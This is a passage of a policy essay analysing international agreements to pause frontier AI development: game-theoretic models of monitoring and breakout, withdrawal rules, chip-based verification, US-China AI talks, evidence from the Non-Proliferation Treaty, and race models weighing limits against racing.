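Gan says no evidence guides the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. We can trust the direction of the effect more, because a secret project that starts with more compute should catch up sooner.

The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The payoffs above use a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the figure is 80 percent, which makes a threat to restart hard to believe. With that risk in the payoffs above, restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, while continuing to wait would be worth 0.6. The follower could cheat openly, knowing that the leader would rather let it win than join such a dangerous race.

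Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat to resume it more believable. Using the simulated risks, Gan finds that an agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. For a pause to last, governments must therefore fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would refuse to resume it.

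Enough monitoring to deter a breakout is also far from enough to prevent one. A breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 68 percent of the time at the deterrence threshold, and about 51 percent of the time if both countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for. Keeping the success rate below 20 percent would take more than twice as much monitoring as they would buy. A government that believes one successful breakout could end humanity would be unlikely to accept these odds, though it should also be willing to pay more than the model assumes.

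Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not what inspectors might learn about a country's other secrets. If this transparency-security trade-off were included, countries would accept less monitoring and the agreement would end sooner.

The model also assumes that the follower has won once it overtakes the paused leader, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day pulls ahead but then slows down, because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is decisive, for instance because the follower can use it to disable the leader's programme.

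The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make agreement harder, and repeated renewals, which could make it easier. It doesn't fit Plan A exactly either, because Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as the agreement in the main example, and would start with more capable AI than Gan's countries have when they stop.

### Slowing only the leader

Gan also considers what happens if the leader restrains its own companies while the follower keeps racing. Two of the rules that reduce the risk from the leader's AI increase the risk to the world. One caps the monthly risk that the leader's companies may run. The other makes them use older AI models for their research. The simulated chance of a global catastrophe depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other one, for example by stopping its programme:

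| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader alone uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The risk cap and the older models slow the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which does less safety research, time to reach the same dangerous level. Under the risk cap, the follower's share of the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

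The finding depends on the assumption in the first column. If both countries continue to the end anyway, the cap makes no difference and using older models helps slightly. Even in the first column, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk by more than half. Gan's model therefore shows that the timing of a limit matters, but not that a leader who slows down alone always makes the world more dangerous.

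If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, because a leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or be overtaken.

### Leaving, and waiting for the end

Finke recommends letting a country leave an AI agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. Finke mainly has in mind an outsider that gets enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so parties that saw the work begin could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction got faster. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

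MIRI's proposal is much stricter. According to a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a country that wants to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large groups of chips. Other countries could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. These rules remove most of what a country could gain by leaving. But a country that left because an outsider's progress alarmed it would lose its chips just when it thought it needed them. A government that foresaw this might refuse to join, or hide some of its chips.

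Finke's proposed agreement would end after five years unless the parties had agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. A new organisation would draft these conditions during the five years. If AI companies were confident that the parties would not renew the agreement, they could spend the final months preparing to race, which is a version of the last-round problem. Finke notes that the limits might have to cover these preparations too.

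Tying the end of the limits to a condition still creates bad incentives. For example, if the limits ended only after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident. If they ended only once a particular country had joined a shared AI project, that country could demand concessions. Companies would also work to satisfy the wording of a condition whether or not AI had become safer.

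### Chips that enforce the rules

Some researchers hope that chips could reduce the temptation to cheat. Hardware-enabled guarantees are secure devices that would check or enforce agreed limits on how a chip is used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that they would speed up detection and so reduce the gain from defecting first. Finke mentions a version in which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop a rival's development by withholding its key.

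In Gan's model, hardware like this would make monitoring cheaper and the response faster. It could also make a breakout less valuable, since a cheat whose chips stopped working would gain little even if nobody restarted a rival programme.

However, Finke assumes that countries will not have such a system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler option that governments could use immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Checking chips' locations remotely is a more advanced alternative, but Scher and colleagues consider remote methods immature. They think owners could probably evade them if nobody knew where the chips were, for instance by not installing an update. Countries would therefore have to find most of the existing chips before they could rely on these methods.

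Chips outside the system, and hidden training in general, would also be worth more to a cheat once everyone else's chips obeyed the rules.

### Researchers who move abroad

A pause would leave many AI researchers unable to do the work they trained for, so an outsider could probably hire them for less than before. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that an outsider could gain a lot from recruiting even a few. A party could also move some of its own research to an outsider's territory, as Germany did with its military training in the 1920s.

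Under the proposed ban, citizens of member countries could not legally fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world, and those who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Member governments would also pay for former AI developers to work on safer projects, so an outsider would have to offer more money to recruit them.

Researchers would still need chips, which would put the coalition in a strong position. Most AI chips come from American designers, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest transistors. The Soviet Union could offer Germany land and secrecy, but a country outside the coalition that hosted AI research would also have to supply equipment it couldn't easily buy or build.

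Better algorithms could weaken this control. If the compute needed kept falling by two-thirds each year, an outsider with 1 percent of what it needed today would have enough in a little over four years. Progress should be slower than that if most of the world's researchers have stopped and the rest have few chips. The MIRI team thinks an outsider would need many years to make up for a lack of compute this way.

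The team suggests bringing outsiders in by giving members access to the coalition's computers for safe uses, banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out and, as a later resort, sabotaging prohibited projects. It cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but that isn't very encouraging, because North Korea still has its nuclear weapons. Withholding chips looks more promising than punishing a country after it has succeeded, at least while a few suppliers control the market.

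### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have started to discuss AI but have not agreed to limit its development. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

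The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of the US-China dialogue on AI. The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Earlier that month, Bessent said he hoped the two governments would set up a way to warn each other of risks and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

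Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An attacker could remove human approval from a weapon system by changing its software, so this promise would be much harder to verify than a limit on data centres.

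Trump has said he and Xi both want reasonable AI rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But in Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent has stressed that safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

These steps could still help a later agreement. Shared testing standards would make it easier to agree on what to limit, and a working incident channel could save time if one side suspected a breakout. But the steps don't include inspections, a count of chips or a limit on training, and both proposals for a pause need all three.

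The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, though The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress and differing views within the American government. Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year.

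## Whether bad incentives are a reason not to regulate

Some people conclude from incentives like these that countries should not try to limit AI at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Limits bind careful developers, because careful developers are the ones who accept them.
- Less careful developers keep going.
- Nobody can detect their cheating, or respond to it, in time.
- Limits therefore leave the world worse off than no limits.

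Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a recent version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he cannot see how to convince them to stop without meaningful enforcement. He does not oppose regulation in general, and in a later essay he calls it painful that legislation moves so much more slowly than AI.

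Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect other examples. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan treats winning the race as imperative. OpenAI has cited competition with China in opposing restrictions on training models with copyrighted material, though these restrictions would slow development far less than a pause would.

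Nora Belrose reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that a pause could make later progress more sudden, leaving researchers less time to notice and fix problems. One reader replied that she was criticising a pause by a few countries, not a step towards international rules. Another agreed that a halt by one company or country would help the least responsible developers, but thought a pause could be useful if governments used it to set up rules for afterwards.

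Others reject the conclusion. Scher and colleagues want an international halt, and Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause now if it were up to him.

### Whether limits bind only the careful

Voluntary agreements tend to attract countries that have little wish to do what the agreements forbid. Several regions have treaties that ban nuclear weapons from their territory. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li found that among the 109 states eligible to join one, those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify. Argentina once dismissed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

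But if a treaty binds only countries that would have behaved well anyway, it doesn't hold them back much either. Downs and colleagues compare governments to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time but may still make few mistakes, because they have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break. A shallow treaty may achieve little, but it can't give outsiders much of a lead. The argument against regulation therefore applies mainly to deep limits, which stop careful countries from doing something they would otherwise have done.

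Deep limits are rarer, and Downs and colleagues think they usually need stronger enforcement. World trade is one of their examples. Under the old trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much lower trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member agrees to block it. There are exceptions, such as the START treaty, which cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 percent with little provision for enforcement, though the Soviet collapse makes that case hard to judge.

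Abram and Antonia Chayes belong to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, which treats violations as problems to solve together. They object that sanctions work mainly against weak countries, that only major powers can impose them alone, and that retaliation for a minor violation can set off a long series of reprisals. They would rather settle disputes, help countries that lack money or expertise, and make every country's conduct easier to see. They argue that a high chance of discovery can deter cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces what a country expects to gain.

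This can work, but only with good detection. If a secret programme is worth 6 to Norland, less 2 for hiding it, a penalty of 6 deters it when the chance of detection is above one-third. Without a penalty, the chance has to be above two-thirds.

The managerial approach seems well suited to a company that misreads a reporting rule or a government that can't afford inspectors, but much less so to a government that hides a training run because it hopes to win. Still, both schools accept that countries mostly keep the agreements they sign, so neither supports the assumption that less careful countries ignore every limit.

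### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked

The NPT is the best test of how much a treaty restrains countries that might otherwise ignore it, because scholars have studied it statistically. But countries choose whether to join, so simple comparisons of members and non-members are misleading. Suppose 80 countries don't want nuclear weapons and 20 do. The 80 join a treaty and build nothing, while 10 of the other 20 build a bomb. Half of the non-members and none of the members then have nuclear weapons, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

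The real figures are similar. *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Lee and Nacht, 2020) lists only five countries outside the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. All but South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have nuclear weapons.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) deal most directly with the problem that the countries that join may be those that already had little interest in nuclear weapons. They used each country's circumstances in a given year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely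 to join. In this matched group, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

Outsiders were therefore almost six times as likely to pursue the bomb. However, matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide that. Two countries might look alike in the data even though only one wants a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far but thinks statistics may never settle the question.

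Another comparison is with forecasts from before the treaty. In 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more might get them within a decade, according to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021). Today nine countries have them, and South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them.

Kennedy was describing how bad things might get, so judging the treaty against his figure can make it look too successful. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had predicted only eight more nuclear states, for a total of 12. It made this forecast five years before the NPT existed, and thought cost, moral pressure and a lack of military need might deter many other countries. Measured against that forecast, the treaty has a shortfall of only three countries to explain, and American promises to protect allies and pressure from both superpowers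 may account for some of it.

Even so, the treaty probably prevented some countries from building nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has managed to produce them while under the treaty and its inspections. Israel, India and Pakistan built them outside the treaty, but other countries' restraint still had value.

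The comparison with AI has an important limit. The NPT let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 keep them, whereas a pause on frontier AI would stop the leaders first.

### How rivals behave in a dangerous race

The claim that less careful developers will keep going does not cover how they would behave if a rival dropped out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team can speed up by taking fewer safety precautions.

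Each of *n* teams draws an ability at random between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

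*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if the formula gives a safety level above 1. More rivals and more enmity both increase the danger. When ability counts for more (a higher *µ*), cutting corners helps less and the danger falls. With *e* at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
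|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information makes this race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. But more rivals don't always increase the risk. Suppose teams know only their own ability, enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5. The risk then falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

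The model counts against the argument for staying in a race. If one of two teams drops out, the other has no reason to cut corners and chooses full safety, so the risk in the first column would fall to zero. But this assumes that the remaining team fears a disaster as much as the team that left, and believes that the other team is gone. In Gan's model, where the follower does less safety research, some one-sided rules can raise the risk instead.

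The first atomic bomb is a reason to doubt that a country will be very cautious once its rival has dropped out of a race. The United States had feared a German bomb, but it carried out the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had urged a delay for more calculations. The calculations showed that ignition was improbable, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the test.

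Their own model adds luck to a race between two countries. A parameter *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If one country is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting its safety effort, it wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6 and 99 percent when *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a country's chance of winning.

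Luck also changes the effect of information. Countries that can see each other's abilities may relax if they are far apart, or race harder if they are close. In the main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with missiles and satellites. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev exaggerated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own because it thought it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have slowed the race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, everyone could see that it was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. These cases show that both effects can happen, but not how often they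 do. Another of the paper's examples, which treats South Africa's nuclear programme as close behind a capable leader, fits the model poorly.

The leading American and Chinese AI models are only months apart. If a small lead is decisive, publishing more about these models could make an open race more dangerous. Under a pause, however, countries need that information to know that nobody is racing, so this danger is not a good argument against inspections.

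A disaster could also come from the country that loses the race. If both countries' precautions matter equally and enmity is 0.9, each may choose up to 45 percent less safety than if only the winner's precautions mattered. Each country's own precautions then prevent only part of the danger, so it has less reason to slow down to take them.

A country that is behind may hold back for its own reasons. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This supports part of the case against one-sided limits, because a leader that stops makes it easier for the follower to catch up. In a related model in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing other discoveries with a follower that gives up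 the dangerous technology.

### Whether cheating always goes unanswered

NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from an American organisation that works on nuclear security, lists three things that an agreement's survival may depend on: detecting a significant violation, detecting it soon enough, and responding. Past agreements have failed at different points:

| Limit | Who kept going | Detection and response | Worse than no limit? |
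|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet Union | Little proof until a scientist defected in 1989 | Unclear |
| 1958 pause in nuclear testing | Soviet Union, from 1961 | Immediate detection; American tests within weeks | Probably not |
| Montreal Protocol | Illegal CFC-11 producers | Detection after about six years, then a Chinese crackdown | No |
| Missile export guidelines | China, selling armed drones | Open sales, but no effective response | Probably not |
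| NPT | A few outsiders and cheats | Mixed; weak response to North Korea | Almost certainly not |

None of these cases is good evidence that the limit left the world worse off than no limit would have, even though somebody kept pursuing the restricted technology in every case and the response was often slow or weak. In most of them, a few years of cheating did not bring a decisive advantage, so a late response was better than none. People who expect a short lead in AI to be decisive can reasonably say that these precedents are too reassuring.

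### Whether racing is better than a limit

A limit can fail in several ways and still be better than a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, then change two of them.

First, they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. They list five catastrophic risks, including AI takeover, misuse and a preventive war, and argue that making AI do what its developers intend would by itself remove only the risk of takeover. They add that tests for dangerous abilities are much less useful if a developer would lose too much by stopping after a failed test.

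They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its models, copy them by distillation or sabotage its data centres.

Racing is still never the worse choice in the revised table. If the rival holds back, both options are worth 3, and if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. The case against racing therefore depends on a country's choice affecting what its rival does. If racing makes the rival certain to race too, racing is worth 1. If *q* is the chance that the rival responds to restraint with restraint, holding back is worth 3*q*, which is more than 1 when *q* is above one-third. With the original value of 2 for mutual racing, *q* would have to be above two-thirds.

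Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the ranking of their payoffs, so these thresholds are illustrations. Still, they show that a limit can be worth trying even if the rival is more likely than not to break it. They also show why inspections and penalties matter, since both raise *q*.

The claim that China would race whatever the United States did implies that *q* is close to zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country is certain to race, and cite a 2025 study that found no good public evidence that China was trying to reach human-level AI first. That study is now more than a year old, and Chinese companies have since invested heavily in catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if a rival were certain to race.

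Even then, a country with a lead could use part of it to pause. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate over pausing AI, gives an example in which the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West could pause for slightly less than two years and still finish first, though it might misjudge the size of its lead or when to pause.

### Famous failures and quiet successes

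Evidence about treaties also depends on which cases people study. Suppose 20 out of 100 agreements fail, and historians write about 10 of the failures and 8 of the successes. Someone who reads everything they write will conclude that 56 percent of agreements fail, rather than 20 percent.

Arms control's failures are probably easier to see than its successes. Biopreparat left defectors, abandoned laboratories and decades of argument about what went wrong, while a government that considered building a weapon and decided against it may leave only a few memos. Squassoni notes that people sometimes take the NPT's success for granted, while North Korea's withdrawal still gets a great deal of attention.

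This bias may also encourage new violations. Kaplow found that past violations affect whether other states comply, and famous ones can make an agreement's record look worse than it is.

But undiscovered cheating creates a bias in the other direction, because it looks like compliance. Until the late 1980s, a researcher could easily have counted the Soviet Union as complying with the ban on biological weapons. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so we can learn how agreements fail from a list of famous failures, but not how often they do.

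### What must be shown for each technology

Careful countries tend to join first in most cases, because countries are free to refuse. The other premises depend on the technology and the proposed limit.

Whether less careful developers can keep going depends on what they need and who sells it. A biological weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine maker, but a coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could slow AI developers outside it.

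Detection depends on how visible the work is, and in AI, large data centres are far more visible than research on algorithms. How quickly others must respond depends on how long a lead takes to become decisive, and nobody has shown whether that would take weeks or years for AI.

The conclusion also depends on how dangerous an open race would be. People who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe see less to gain from a limit, and can reasonably reject one they expect a rival to break. Those who think a race would probably end in disaster should accept a much less reliable agreement.

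The case against regulation is strongest for a strict limit that binds only the leading country while a capable rival is close behind. It is much weaker for a limit that both countries accept and can check, and it hardly applies to rules that impose little burden, such as a duty to report large training runs. But if the compute needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling, a limit that inspectors can enforce today may be easy to break in secret a few years from now.
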